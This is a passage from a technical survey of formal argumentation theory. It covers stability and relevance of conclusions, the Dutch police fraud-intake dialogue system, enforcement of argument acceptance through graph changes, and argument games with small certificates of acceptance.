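2. A shop with a deliberately misspelled address is usually deceptive.
3. A shop with unrealistically low prices is usually deceptive.
4. A shop registered with a trustmark company is usually not deceptive.

Suppose an investigator knows only that the address resembles a popular shop's. Rules 1 and 2 give an argument for deception that nothing attacks, so deception is defended but not stable. If the investigator learns that the shop has a trustmark, rule 4 gives an equally strong argument against deception, so deception is blocked. If the investigator finds that the address is not a misspelling, deception is out.

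There are two minimal ways to make deception stably defended. Both rule out a trustmark. One also confirms the misspelling by direct observation, and the other confirms the low prices, which support deception even if the address turns out to be innocent. The findings relevant to this status are therefore "no trustmark", "misspelling" and "low prices".

Sometimes either answer to a question is relevant for the same status. Odekerken and colleagues give the example of a conclusion that follows from q by one rule and from not-q by another. The conclusion has no argument until the question about q is answered, and either answer makes it defended.

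A theory of this kind can produce exponentially many arguments, so building the whole argument graph may be impractical. Odekerken and colleagues avoid this by computing the grounded extension from sets of rules, which takes at most half as many rounds as there are rules. A conclusion's status can therefore be found in polynomial time. Stability is coNP-complete, as it is for incomplete frameworks, but relevance is Σ2-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

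The extra difficulty arises because a question can stay unanswered. In an incomplete framework, we can test U by settling everything else and comparing two finished graphs. With rules, settling everything else may hide q's relevance. The hardness proof uses questions to which either answer would support the claim. Once we answer one of them, the claim no longer depends on q. To show that q is relevant, we must leave those questions open and check that the claim survives however we answer them later. This gives the form "there is a set of answers such that for every further set of answers ...", which is Σ2.

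### A dialogue with someone reporting fraud

The Netherlands Police applied this approach to complaints about online trade fraud. The intake system has a set of rules describing such fraud and a list of facts that a citizen can usually supply. The inquiry is a loop:

1. Read the complaint and add the facts found in it to the knowledge base.
2. Compute the status of "this person is a victim of fraud" and test whether it is stable. If it is, stop.
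3. Otherwise, ask a question with at least one relevant answer.
4. Add the answer to the knowledge base and return to step 2.

Suppose someone reports that an item ordered from a web shop has not arrived after three months. Under one of the rules, simplified here, this counts as fraud if the person paid, waited long enough without receiving anything, and was not dealing with a trusted shop. Nobody has mentioned payment, so there is no argument for fraud yet, but there could be one later. The system asks whether the person paid. If they did, it goes on to ask about the shop. If they did not, no further fact can produce an argument for fraud, and the system stops asking questions.

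Odekerken, Borg and Bex reported in 2024 that hundreds of people a day had used the system since its launch in September 2019. It relied on earlier algorithms from the same line of research, and their practical test of stability was inexact.

Grounded semantics suits this setting because it gives a single cautious verdict. Leaving out strict rules, which have no exceptions, also suits it, because combining them safely takes expertise in argumentation that most police staff don't have. Treating answers as certain is more debatable. No argument can attack an observation, so if a complainant wrongly remembers paying, the verdict can be stable but wrong.

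### Algorithms and run times

Odekerken and colleagues wrote the first exact algorithms for stability and relevance in this setting. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer states facts, rules and constraints, and a solver searches for sets of statements that fit them. To test whether fraud is stably defended, the solver searches for a consistent set of further answers under which fraud is not defended. If none exists, the conclusion is stable.

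Relevance needs repeated calls, as in the counterexample-guided method for acceptance. To test whether q is relevant for a status, the algorithm does the following:

1. Propose a consistent set of answers that includes q. If none is left, q is not relevant.
2. Check whether the conclusion stably has the status given these answers. If not, the solver returns a larger set of answers in which the status fails. Exclude every subset of that larger set and return to step 1.
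3. Check whether the conclusion would still be stable without q. If so, exclude the proposed set and everything that contains it, and return to step 1. If not, q is relevant.

A variant finds all the relevant answers at once by trying to remove each member of a successful set in turn. On the police rules, it took about half as long as testing each answer separately.

The police theory has 60 statements, 30 of them queryable, and 43 rules. Odekerken and colleagues tested it on 351 knowledge bases, made up of the empty one and 25 random selections of answers for each size from 1 to 14. They also generated larger theories at random, and limited each run to 600 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory.

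| Task | Police rules: mean time (longest) | Largest random theories with every case solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability, inexact method | 0.1 s (0.1 s) | 5,000 statements |
| Stability, exact | 0.1 s (0.1 s) | 5,000 statements |
| Stability, exact, allowing preferences between rules | 0.1 s (0.1 s) | 2,500 statements |
| Relevance of one answer | 0.2 s (4.8 s) | 90 statements |
| Relevance of one answer, allowing preferences | 0.4 s (13.6 s) | 80 statements |

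The exact stability test was also faster than the inexact one on large theories. With 5,000 statements, the largest size tested, it took 1 second on average, while the inexact test took 82 seconds. The inexact test gave the wrong stability label in 69 of 1,689 cases on the police rules, about 4 percent, and in 109 of 714,431 on the random theories. These mistakes lead to unnecessary questions but never to stopping too early.

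The gap between stability and relevance is much larger in the random theories than in the police data. With 150 statements, the relevance algorithm solved only 13 of 75 cases without preferences. The police rules are small and arranged roughly as a tree, which probably helps. Even there, the relevance algorithm took longest when the knowledge base was nearly empty, as it is at the start of a dialogue. The test cases combined real rules with random answers, so actual complaints may leave different questions open.

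### Why the abstract version gives different answers

Translating the rules into an incomplete framework would be simpler, because the existing algorithms could then be used, but this can miss stably defended conclusions. The natural translation makes every argument that already exists definite and every argument that could appear later uncertain. If an argument is stably in on this graph, its conclusion is stably defended in the rule-based theory. Odekerken and colleagues show with a second web shop example that the converse fails.

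This shop claims to be old, has a page on a review site and has few reviews. If it registered only recently, its claim to be old is false, which makes it suspect. If it registered long ago, it should have more reviews, and their absence makes it suspect. The conclusion "suspect" is stable because it holds in both cases, but neither argument for it does. An investigator who tests the stability of one argument at a time would therefore keep asking for information.

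The abstract graph can also make information seem relevant when it is not. Suppose a traveller could take the train or the bike on a day in April. The case for the bike assumes that there will be no snow, as is usual in April. On the abstract graph, adding the argument "it will snow" defeats the case for the bike and leaves the train as the accepted choice, so the weather forecast seems relevant to accepting the train. But snow usually stops the trains as well, so it also adds an argument that no trains are running, and the train is not defended whatever the forecast is.

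The translation fails here because it allows completions in which one argument appears without another that depends on the same fact. Dependencies between uncertain arguments, such as the IMPLY constraints introduced earlier, could exclude these impossible completions. They wouldn't fix the web shop example on their own, because the test would still have to follow the conclusion across several arguments.

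### Arguments missing from the list

A stable verdict is final only if the list of possible arguments is complete. The police system comes closer to a complete list than most inquiries do, because its designers chose both the rules and the questions. In that system, a verdict is stable if no answer to a listed question can change it under the current rules. A new kind of fraud may need a new rule, and Odekerken and colleagues leave theories with changing sets of rules to future work.

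If the list of arguments may be incomplete, a rejection can be safer than an acceptance. Suppose an unlisted argument turns up that has no attackers and attacks only one other argument. It can overturn any accepted claim, even a stably accepted one, by attacking it directly. A rejected claim with several accepted attackers is harder to overturn because, on a tree, the new argument can remove only one of them.

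A reviewer who stops at the first stable verdict may not know how well it would withstand new arguments. Once E is confirmed in the larger patch dispute, C is stably out and A, D and G become irrelevant. If B is also in, C stays out even if someone finds an unexpected answer to E. If G is present, B is out, and the same answer makes C acceptable. The reviewer who stopped after E doesn't know which case applies. When new arguments are likely and a wrong rejection or acceptance would have serious consequences, it can therefore be worth asking questions that are irrelevant according to the list.

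## Enforcement: what it takes to get a claim accepted or rejected

In the full patch graph, C is out because B attacks it and D defeats A, the only argument that attacks B. Someone who wants to ship the patch may ask what would have to change for C to be accepted. This is an enforcement problem. Baumann and Brewka introduced enforcement in 2010, in the same paper as their types of expansion.

An extension enforcement problem consists of a framework, a semantics, a set T of the framework's arguments, and a list of permitted changes. Non-strict enforcement requires T to be contained in some extension of the changed framework, while strict enforcement requires T itself to be an extension of it.

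For the patch, one new argument Z without attackers gets C accepted if it attacks either B or D.

| Target of Z | Example of Z | Labels | Grounded extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | "The crash report came from an older version." | Z and D in, A and B out, C in | {C, D, Z} |
| D | "The latest build runs the check in batch mode too." | Z in, D out, A in, B out, C in | {A, C, Z} |

Both additions enforce {C} non-strictly. Neither enforces it strictly, because the extension also contains other arguments.

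### What new arguments can achieve

Baumann and Brewka proved that a strong expansion can non-strictly enforce any conflict-free set T, and Baumann and colleagues extended the result to further semantics. The proof adds one argument, Z, which has no attackers and attacks every argument outside T. Z is therefore in, and every argument it attacks is out. The members of T are in because all their attackers are outside T and therefore out. The resulting extension is T together with Z under grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics.

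Any argument that doesn't attack itself forms a conflict-free set on its own, so the theorem covers almost every claim. Getting a claim rejected is just as easy, since one unattacked argument against it is enough.

These results hold however good the existing arguments are. The proof assumes that someone can produce an argument that defeats all opposition and that nobody can answer. The reviewer therefore learns nothing about the patch from knowing that some new argument would get C accepted. The question is informative only if the permitted changes are limited to arguments that people could actually make. For example, if the reviewer finds that the crash report came from the current version, the first addition in the table is no longer available.

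Expansions still have limits, because they remove nothing:

- No expansion can enforce a set with an internal conflict, such as {B, C}. The attack from B to C stays in the graph whatever else we add.
- No normal expansion can strictly enforce a set that isn't admissible, such as {A, C}. D attacks A, and neither A nor C attacks D. A normal expansion can't add an attack between these old arguments.
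- If the grounded extension is empty, no normal expansion can turn a non-empty set of old arguments into the grounded extension, as Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues show in *Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation as an Optimization Problem*. A non-empty grounded extension always contains an argument without attackers. Every old argument has an attacker, so the unattacked one must be new. In the Nixon example, {R} cannot become the grounded extension, although {N, R} can.
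- No weak expansion can make T a complete extension if T leaves out an old argument that it defends. In the patch graph, {D} defends B. A weak expansion adds no attacks on B, so {D} still defends B and is still not complete.

Changing the semantics can also get a set accepted, even if the graph stays the same. In the original Nixon graph, R is undecided under grounded semantics but belongs to a preferred extension. Baumann and colleagues call this liberal enforcement and compare it to how criminal and civil law require different evidence.

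### Counting the changes

Baumann asks for the smallest number of attacks that a permitted change must add or remove to get T into an extension. This number is infinity if no permitted change can do so. New arguments don't add to the count, because an argument with no attacks to or from it leaves every conflict as it was.

There are infinitely many ways to expand a graph, so we can't find the minimum by trying them all. Baumann proves a formula that needs only the original graph. For expansions under complete or preferred semantics, it works as follows:

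1. List the conflict-free sets that contain T.
2. For each set, count the arguments that attack it and that it doesn't attack back.
3. Take the smallest count.

The conflict-free sets containing C are {C}, {C, D} and {A, C}. The only unanswered attacker is B for the first two sets and D for the third. Getting C accepted therefore takes one attack, by Z on either B or D.

The formula is correct because each unanswered attacker needs at least one new attack against it, and a single new argument can make all these attacks. For the same reason, strong, normal and arbitrary expansions need the same minimum number of new attacks. Being allowed to add attacks between old arguments doesn't reduce that number.

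If attacks can also be removed, the sets in step 1 need not be conflict-free, and the count for each set includes the attacks inside it. The cost is then always finite. These costs are for the full patch graph.

| Arguments to be accepted together | Weak expansions | Strong, normal or arbitrary expansions | Any additions and removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | infinite | 1 | 1 |
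| A, C | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | infinite | infinite | 3 |

Removing an attack sometimes takes fewer changes than adding new ones. In an example adapted from Baumann, B and E ("It deletes saved settings") both attack C. Argument W, "Everything this tester reports is wrong, including this", attacks B, E and itself. Getting C accepted by adding attacks takes two, one on B and one on E. Removing W's attack on itself takes only one change, because W is then accepted and defeats both B and E.

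The smallest change that gets a claim accepted may also be made far from the claim. Baumann and colleagues describe a claim with two objections, a single reply that answers both, and an argument that defeats this reply. One new attack on the argument that defeats the reply is enough to get the claim accepted, whereas attacking the objections takes two.

Getting a claim rejected never takes more than one new attack when new arguments are allowed, but getting one accepted can take many more. If E is added to the full patch graph, the number needed to get C accepted rises to two. One new argument, "Both reports describe an older version", could attack both B and E, but Baumann counts attacks, so the total would still be two.

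The verdict alone doesn't show how close a rejected claim is to acceptance. Baumann gives two graphs that differ in one attack and have the same single preferred extension. Getting one rejected argument accepted by expansion takes one new attack in the first graph and two in the second. A reviewer could treat this number as a rough safety margin for a rejection, but it ignores how plausible each attack is, so a rejection that two easy rebuttals would overturn looks safer than one that would take a single rebuttal nobody could support.

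### Changing attacks among fixed arguments

New arguments are not always available. Suppose a reviewer learns that a trusted colleague knows the same four arguments and accepts A and C. The reviewer may then conclude that an attack in the graph is wrong or missing. For such cases, Coste-Marquis and colleagues introduced argument-fixed enforcement, which keeps the arguments and permits any change to the attacks.

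Every non-empty set T can be strictly enforced by removing all attacks and then making every member of T attack every argument outside it. This usually discards most of the graph, so the useful problem is to find the smallest number of changes that enforces T.

To make {A, C} an extension of the patch graph, we have to counter or remove D's attack on A. Adding an attack from A to D is enough under complete, preferred or stable semantics. It is not enough under grounded semantics, because A and D then attack each other and all four arguments are undecided. We must also remove D's attack on A, for a total of two changes. Only removing D's attack makes {A, C, D} the grounded extension, which is enough for non-strict enforcement but not for strict enforcement, because the extension also contains D.

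*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2017) determined how hard it is to decide whether k changes are enough.

| Required type of set | T is exactly such a set | T is part of such a set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admissible | P | NP-complete |
| Stable | P | NP-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
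| Preferred | Σ2-complete | NP-complete |

Strict enforcement is easy for admissible and stable sets because we can count the changes directly. We first remove every attack inside T. For an admissible set, we then add one attack from T on each outside attacker that T doesn't already attack. For a stable extension, we instead add one attack from T on each outside argument that T doesn't already attack.

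Non-strict enforcement is harder because we also have to choose the other members of the extension. When k = 0, we have to decide whether the unchanged graph has an extension containing T. This is NP-complete under stable or preferred semantics, even when T contains only one argument.

Making T a complete extension is difficult because T must not defend any argument outside it, and an attack that protects T may also protect such an argument. Making T a preferred extension also requires ruling out larger admissible sets, which raises the complexity of strict enforcement to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

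Enforcement is NP-complete under grounded semantics, even though we can compute the grounded extension of any one graph quickly. A single change to the graph can bring many arguments into the extension, and the iteration that computes the extension doesn't show where to make that change.

### Finding the cheapest change

Wallner and colleagues solve the NP-complete versions with maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MaxSAT solver must meet every hard condition and satisfies as many soft conditions as possible. The formula has a variable for each possible attack and, for non-strict enforcement, a variable for each argument's membership in the extension. The hard conditions encode the semantics and require T to be accepted. For each ordered pair of arguments, a soft condition is satisfied if the attack from the first to the second is present or absent as in the original graph.

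The patch graph has four arguments, so there are 16 possible attacks, counting self-attacks. Three are present, so three soft conditions are met by keeping an attack and 13 by not adding one. Each violated soft condition is one change. The solver can get C accepted by violating one condition, such as the one that keeps B's attack on C.

Strict enforcement under preferred semantics needs repeated calls. Suppose we want {D} to be a preferred extension of the patch graph:

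1. The MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest graph in which {D} is admissible. At first this is the original graph, with no changes.
2. A SAT solver looks for a larger admissible set. It finds {B, D}, so {D} is not preferred.
3. The program excludes this graph and returns to step 1.

The program then tries graphs with one change until it finds a solution, such as the graph in which B also attacks itself. In that graph, no admissible set contains B, and {C, D} is not admissible because neither C nor D attacks B. Wallner and colleagues note that the search can also start from complete extensions, which immediately rules out the original graph because {D} defends B.

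### Requiring some acceptances and some rejections

Extension enforcement cannot express the goal of having C accepted and D rejected. *Optimal Status Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo) therefore starts from two sets of arguments, P to be accepted and N to be rejected. Only the attacks between arguments can change. In the credulous version, each member of P must belong to at least one extension, and no member of N may belong to any. In the skeptical version, each member of P must belong to every extension, and each member of N must be missing from at least one.

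Their example is a chain of four arguments, the same shape as the patch graph. These are their solutions under preferred semantics, written with the patch's letters.

| Requirement | Added attacks | Preferred extensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C credulously accepted | A on D | {B, D} and {A, C} |
| C skeptically accepted | D on B | {C, D} |
| C credulously accepted, D not | A on D, D on itself | {A, C} |
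| C skeptically accepted, D not | A on D, D on B | {A, C} and {C, D} |

In the last row, D still belongs to one of the two extensions, so failing to be skeptically accepted is a weak form of rejection. Keeping D out of every extension requires the credulous version. That version also treats members of P separately, so two arguments can both meet the requirement by belonging to different extensions, even if they attack each other.

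Required rejections make the credulous problem harder under complete, preferred and stable semantics. If N is empty, the problem is NP-complete, because a solution can include one extension for each member of P. If N is not empty, we also have to show that no extension contains a member of N, which adds a "for every" after the "there is" and makes the problem Σ2-complete. Under grounded semantics, the problem stays NP-complete even with required rejections. The skeptical version under preferred semantics is Σ3-complete even without them, according to Baumann and colleagues.

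The algorithms again use MaxSAT and repeated checks. Niskanen and colleagues point out that the soft conditions can be weighted, so that changing a well-supported attack is penalized more than changing a doubtful one. This partly answers the objection that simply counting changes treats all attacks alike, although someone has to supply the weights.

### Grounded semantics and run times

*Extension Enforcement under Grounded Semantics in Abstract Argumentation* (Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo, 2018) compares three methods for the grounded case. The first uses answer set programming. The second uses a single MaxSAT formula that records the iteration in which each argument enters the grounded extension. The third repeatedly finds the graph that meets a weaker requirement with the fewest changes, then checks its grounded extension. The weaker requirement is that T is a complete extension for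 strict enforcement, or that some admissible set contains T for non-strict enforcement.

When a candidate graph fails, the third method excludes other graphs too. Some changes cannot affect the grounded extension, such as adding an attack on an argument that is already out. So the next candidate must differ from the failed one in at least one attack that could affect the extension.

The test set had 1,340 problems based on competition graphs with up to 300 arguments. The target T was a distorted copy of the grounded extension, made by keeping each accepted argument with a probability of 95 percent and adding each other argument with a probability of 5 percent. The single MaxSAT formula solved the most problems overall. For non-strict enforcement, however, only the third method solved any graphs with 250 arguments. The single formula solved only graphs with fewer than 150 arguments, and answer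 set programming only those with fewer than 50.

The tests of the other enforcement problems used random graphs. In all three studies, the programs had 900 seconds for each problem.

| Problem | Result |
| --- | --- |
| T part of an admissible or stable set, or exactly a complete extension | fastest solver took under 1 second on most graphs with 350 arguments |
| T exactly a preferred extension | under 1 second on most graphs with 175 arguments |
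| Five required credulous acceptances, no rejections, admissible sets | 65 of 70 solved with 80 arguments, 2 of 70 with 200 |
| Required acceptances and rejections, stable semantics | generally solved up to about 100 arguments |

These tests date from 2016 to 2018, so they are a poor guide to the speed of current solvers. They do show that Σ2-complete problems can be manageable in practice, and that the number of requirements matters. The status enforcement program could still handle 200 arguments when two acceptances were required instead of five.

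### Additions that must work in every completion

Everything so far assumes that the person making the changes knows the rest of the graph. Control argumentation frameworks, which Baumann and colleagues describe, drop this assumption. They divide arguments and attacks into three parts:

- The fixed part is certainly present.
- The uncertain part may or may not be present, and can include conflicts whose direction is unknown.
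- The control part contains the arguments and attacks that an agent can choose to add.

A configuration is the agent's choice from the control part. The framework is controllable for a target set of fixed arguments if some configuration puts that set into every extension of every completion. A credulous version requires the set to be in at least one extension of each completion. The agent has to choose before the uncertainty is settled, so the same configuration must work for every completion.

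Suppose B and C are fixed and the objections D and E are uncertain. The patch's defender can use A, the reply G ("The crash report came from an older version") and the reply K ("A backup restores the settings"), which attacks E. Here is the status of C for four of the defender's eight configurations.

| Defender adds | Neither D nor E | Only D | Only E | D and E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | in | out | out | out |
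| G | in | in | out | out |
| A and K | in | out | in | out |
| G and K | in | in | in | in |

The defender should use G and K. Adding A does no harm, but A cannot replace G because D might be present. Without K, no configuration would work in every completion, although G would be enough whenever E is absent. A weaker version of controllability requires success in only one completion, and A alone would satisfy it.

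Non-strict enforcement by strong expansion is the special case of controllability with no uncertain part. For each argument in the graph, we add one control argument that attacks it. The framework is then controllable for T exactly when a strong expansion can enforce T.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a use in automated negotiation. Each agent has an ordinary framework for its own views and a control framework for what it knows about the other agent. To propose an offer, an agent looks for a supporting argument that the other agent would accept in every completion. If there is none, it looks for arguments of its own that would make one acceptable in every completion, and sends them with the offer. Baumann and colleagues assume that an agent's picture of its opponent contains no mistakes but may leave out some of the opponent's arguments, so the opponent can still reject the offer by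 citing one of those.

### Adding premises instead of arguments

Prakken's objection that arguments often can't arrive one at a time also applies to enforcement. In *Enforcing Sets of Formulas in Structured Argumentation*, Borg and Bex therefore study which statements can become accepted when we add statements to a knowledge base.

They prove that any such addition is a normal expansion. Whether one argument attacks another depends only on their contents, so new premises cannot create an attack between old arguments. This rules out many of the changes that argument-fixed enforcement permits. To change the attacks among existing arguments, we would have to revise something else, such as the preferences between them.

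The structure of arguments also limits the effect of a new objection. On the abstract graph, an unattacked Z defeats D and gets C accepted. But the knowledge base may already contain the statement that the check is off in batch mode when the defender adds the statement that it is on. If neither statement is stronger, the arguments based on them attack each other. Under preferred semantics, each statement is then credulously accepted, but neither is skeptically accepted.

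Borg and Bex prove a general version of this for systems without preferences, in which arguments attack each other's premises. They also assume contraposition: if some premises together contradict a statement, then that statement and all but one of the premises contradict the remaining one. Under preferred and stable semantics, extensions then correspond to maximal consistent subsets of the knowledge base, which are sets that cannot take in another of its statements without becoming inconsistent. This gives two tests:

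- A set of statements can be credulously enforced exactly when some addition makes it follow from at least one consistent subset of the enlarged knowledge base.
- It can be skeptically enforced exactly when some addition makes it follow from every maximal consistent subset.

If the knowledge base contains a consistent statement p, at least one maximal consistent subset will contain p after any addition. We can therefore never skeptically enforce not-p, however many statements we add in its favour. Under the same conditions, a credulously accepted statement stays credulously accepted after any addition.

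Preferences change this. If the statement that the check is on comes from a log of the current build and is strictly preferred to the older statement, only its attack succeeds, and the older statement is no longer accepted. This matches the result on the abstract graph, but the defender needs better evidence to get it, whereas the abstract theorem lets anyone add an unanswerable argument without such evidence.

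Statements about an unrelated subject are easier to add. If the system guarantees that irrelevant information doesn't affect a conclusion, any consistent set of statements that shares no basic terms with the knowledge base can be added, and the set's consequences are accepted both credulously and skeptically.

In the Dutch police system for online fraud, the permitted additions are the answers to a fixed list of questions. Enforcement then means finding answers that would get "this person is a victim of fraud" accepted. Borg and Bex establish in general when enforcement is possible and leave finding suitable additions to future work. The later algorithms for relevance carry out such a search. The police can choose which questions to ask but not the answers, so from an enforcing set of answers they learn only which findings would support a conclusion of fraud.

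## How much of the graph must be shown, and who chooses

A developer defending the patch in a meeting states the claim, waits for objections and answers them, without presenting the whole argument graph. Argument games turn such an exchange into a test of acceptance. A proponent defends a claim, an opponent attacks it, and the claim is accepted exactly when the proponent can win however the opponent plays.

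### The grounded game

Caminada, in *Strong Admissibility Revisited*, describes the standard game for grounded semantics. The proponent begins by stating the claim, and the players then take turns under four rules:

1. The opponent must state an attacker of the proponent's last argument.
2. The proponent must state an attacker of the opponent's last argument.
3. The proponent may not state the same argument twice, but the opponent may.
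4. A player who has no permitted move loses.

In the full patch dispute, the proponent states C, the opponent answers with B, the proponent replies with A, and the opponent answers with D. Nothing attacks D, so the proponent loses. If the claim is B instead, the opponent answers with A, and the proponent replies with D and wins. Both results agree with the grounded extension, {B, D}.

The players had no choices here, because no argument in the patch graph has more than one attacker. Suppose instead that C has two attackers, the crash report (B) and E ("It deletes saved settings"). The proponent can answer B with A or G ("The crash report came from an older version"), and E with K ("A backup restores the settings"). D still attacks A. If the opponent attacks C with B and the proponent replies with G, the proponent wins. This doesn't prove that C is accepted, because the opponent could have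 chosen E. If K did not exist, C would be out, even though the opponent would still have lost this play.

A winning strategy is a tree that has the claim at its root and covers every choice the opponent has. Each of the proponent's arguments has all its attackers as children, each of the opponent's arguments has exactly one reply as its child, and every branch ends with one of the proponent's arguments. In the example, the strategy consists of C, the attacks B and E, and the replies G and K. The proponent never has to mention A, which would have lost to D. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it.

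Without rule 3, some plays would never end. If the claim is R, the Republican argument about Nixon, the opponent answers with the Quaker argument Q. Only R attacks Q, so the players would repeat R and Q forever. Under rule 3, the proponent loses once the opponent plays Q, which is correct because the grounded extension is empty. In a graph with n arguments, the proponent can move at most n times, so every play ends within 2n moves. The rule binds only the proponent because only the proponent has to trace the claim back to arguments that nothing attacks, and repeating an argument in its own defence doesn't help to do that.

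Preferred semantics allows this kind of circular defence. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) gives an example in which d attacks the claim c, e and f attack both d and each other, and g attacks f. The proponent answers d with e, and the opponent attacks e with f. The proponent can then win the grounded game by defeating f with g. Repeating e would lose that game, but it is enough to show that c belongs to some preferred extension. To show this, the proponent only needs to answer every attack without using an argument that the opponent also uses, even if the play goes on forever.

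### One reply to each attack, but every attack

To prove that a claim is accepted, the proponent has to answer every attack but can choose the best reply to each and ignore the others. To prove that the claim is rejected, the opponent has to deal with every reply but needs only one good attack on each of the proponent's arguments.

A judge can confirm that a reply exists by reading it, but can't confirm in the same way that no further attack exists. If the opponent falls silent after G, perhaps nothing attacks G, or perhaps the opponent hasn't thought of the argument that does. Someone with the complete graph can check which is true, but someone with only the arguments stated so far can't, because those are the same in both cases.

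For some infinite graphs, even a complete description is not enough. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) describes a graph of numbered arguments in which argument n attacks argument m exactly when computer program m, given its own number as input, stops at step n. We can check any single pair by running program m for n steps, and no argument has more than one attacker. But argument m has an attacker only if program m eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. However many possible attackers we check without finding one, a later one may still attack. Andrews and San Mauro therefore mostly study graphs for which a program can list all the attackers of any given argument.

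### The sizes of a graph, a strategy and a play

In an example tree, the claim and every argument on the first five levels below it have three attackers each, and the arguments on the sixth level have none. The claim is accepted because the arguments on the lowest level are the proponent's.

The whole tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 arguments. A winning strategy has 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 9 + 27 + 27 = 79, because it contains the claim, every attacker of the claim and of the replies, but only one reply to each attacker. A single play follows one branch and has 7.

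| What the players show | Arguments | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole tree | 1,093 | the status of every argument |
| A winning strategy | 79 | that the claim is accepted, provided that nothing else attacks the proponent's 40 arguments |
| A single play | 7 | that the proponent can answer one particular series of attacks |

The strategy contains 27 plays, one for each of the last attacks. If the proponent had no reply to one of those attacks, the strategy would fail, but an opponent who chose attacks at random would make that attack in only 1 play out of 27. A proponent's win in a single play is therefore good evidence only if the opponent knows where to attack.

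A strategy is much smaller than the graph because the proponent's choices remove most of the branches at every second level. If each argument has b attackers and the tree has 2k levels below the root, the lowest level has b^(2k) arguments in the whole tree and b^k, the square root, in a strategy. With ten attackers per argument and six levels, the whole tree has 1,111,111 arguments, a strategy has 2,221, and a single play has 7.

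A strategy of this size has no spare replies. On the graph of the 79 stated arguments, a new, unanswerable objection to any of the proponent's 40 arguments causes the claim to be rejected. On the whole tree, only an objection to the claim itself would do so, because an objection further down defeats one reply and leaves the proponent two others to the same attack. The proponent can therefore often restore the claim after a new objection by revealing a reply that had seemed unnecessary.

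### Certificates of acceptance

When branches of a graph share arguments, a strategy tree may contain the same argument many times. Caminada describes a family of graphs in which the tree grows exponentially with the size of the graph. One graph in the family has 40 arguments and a strategy tree of 4,093 nodes. We can avoid the repetition by recording only which arguments the proponent uses.

Strongly admissible sets, which Baroni and Giacomin introduced, are the right kind of set for this purpose. Each member of such a set is defended by a strongly admissible subset of the other members, which rules out circular defence. In the patch dispute without D, {A, C} is strongly admissible because A needs no defence and defends C. In the Nixon example, {R} is admissible but not strongly admissible, because only R defends R. The arguments that the proponent uses in a winning strategy always form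 a strongly admissible set, and an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when some strongly admissible set contains it.

A strongly admissible set can therefore serve as a certificate of acceptance. The grounded extension is the largest such set, but a much smaller one may be enough for a single claim. On the tree with 1,093 arguments, the grounded extension has 820 members, but the proponent's 40 arguments are enough to certify the claim.

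To check a certificate, we can number the arguments:

- An accepted argument without attackers gets the number 1.
- A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers.
- Any other accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers.

In the patch dispute without D, A gets the number 1, B gets 2 and C gets 3. If a defence is circular, as it is for R, some arguments never get a number. The check takes polynomial time.

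Finding the smallest certificate is much harder. Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, note that even guaranteeing a set within a fixed factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. They therefore use a fast method without such a guarantee. It labels arguments starting from those without attackers until it reaches the claim, then works back from the claim and keeps only what the claim needs. They tested it on 277 graphs from two solver competitions, measuring a certificate's size by counting both its accepted arguments and the rejected ones they answer. The certificates averaged 25 percent of the size of the full grounded labelling, and 91 percent of them were as small as possible. An exact solver took 12.5 seconds longer on average to find the smallest certificate.

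Someone who checks a certificate needs to know every attacker of its members, but nothing else about the graph. As with the full grounded extension, arguments added later don't affect the certificate if they attack none of its members, but one overlooked attack on a member can invalidate it.

Caminada also discusses a game that produces such a certificate in a single play. When the opponent asks why an argument is in, the proponent must list all its attackers and say that they are out. When the opponent asks why an argument is out, the proponent must name one accepted attacker. The opponent concedes each point once the answers settle it. The number of moves is at most three times the number of labelled arguments, so the graph with 40 arguments needs at most 120. One win is enough because the proponent must list every attacker, whereas in the standard game the opponent picks one. In a real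 dispute, the proponent has a reason to omit some attackers, so someone else must check that the lists are complete.

Certificates become larger when arguments depend on smaller arguments, because an objection to a smaller argument also threatens the larger one. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) represents these dependencies separately from attacks and proves that every accepted argument has a justification that includes all its subarguments and defends each of them.

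### Sets that work whatever else is stated

A certificate works even if some of the other arguments in the graph are missing. Ulbricht and Wallner use this property to define strong explanations in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*. A strong explanation of a claim is a set of arguments such that the claim is credulously accepted in every part of the graph that contains the set, where a part is any selection of arguments together with all the attacks between them.

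In the tree with 1,093 arguments, the proponent's 40 arguments are a strong explanation. Once all 40 are stated, the claim remains accepted no matter which of the other 1,053 are also stated. The proponent could therefore present all 40 before any attacks are made.

A strong explanation can be smaller than any extension that contains the claim. Here is a version of Ulbricht and Wallner's main example for the patch. C, B and A are as before, and there are two more arguments:

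- J, "A new parser has replaced that check and handles empty input", attacks both A and B.
- L, "The new parser is not in this release", attacks J.

On the whole graph, an admissible set that contains C must also contain A and L, because L is the only defence of A against J. But {A, C} is already a strong explanation:

- If J is missing, A defeats B.
- If J is present and L is missing, J defeats A but also defeats B.
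- If both are present, L defeats J, so A defeats B again.

C is accepted in each case, so a judge who has read A and C doesn't need to find out whether the new parser is in the release. The arguments in a strong explanation may support the claim in different cases, so even a minimal explanation can contain two arguments that attack each other.

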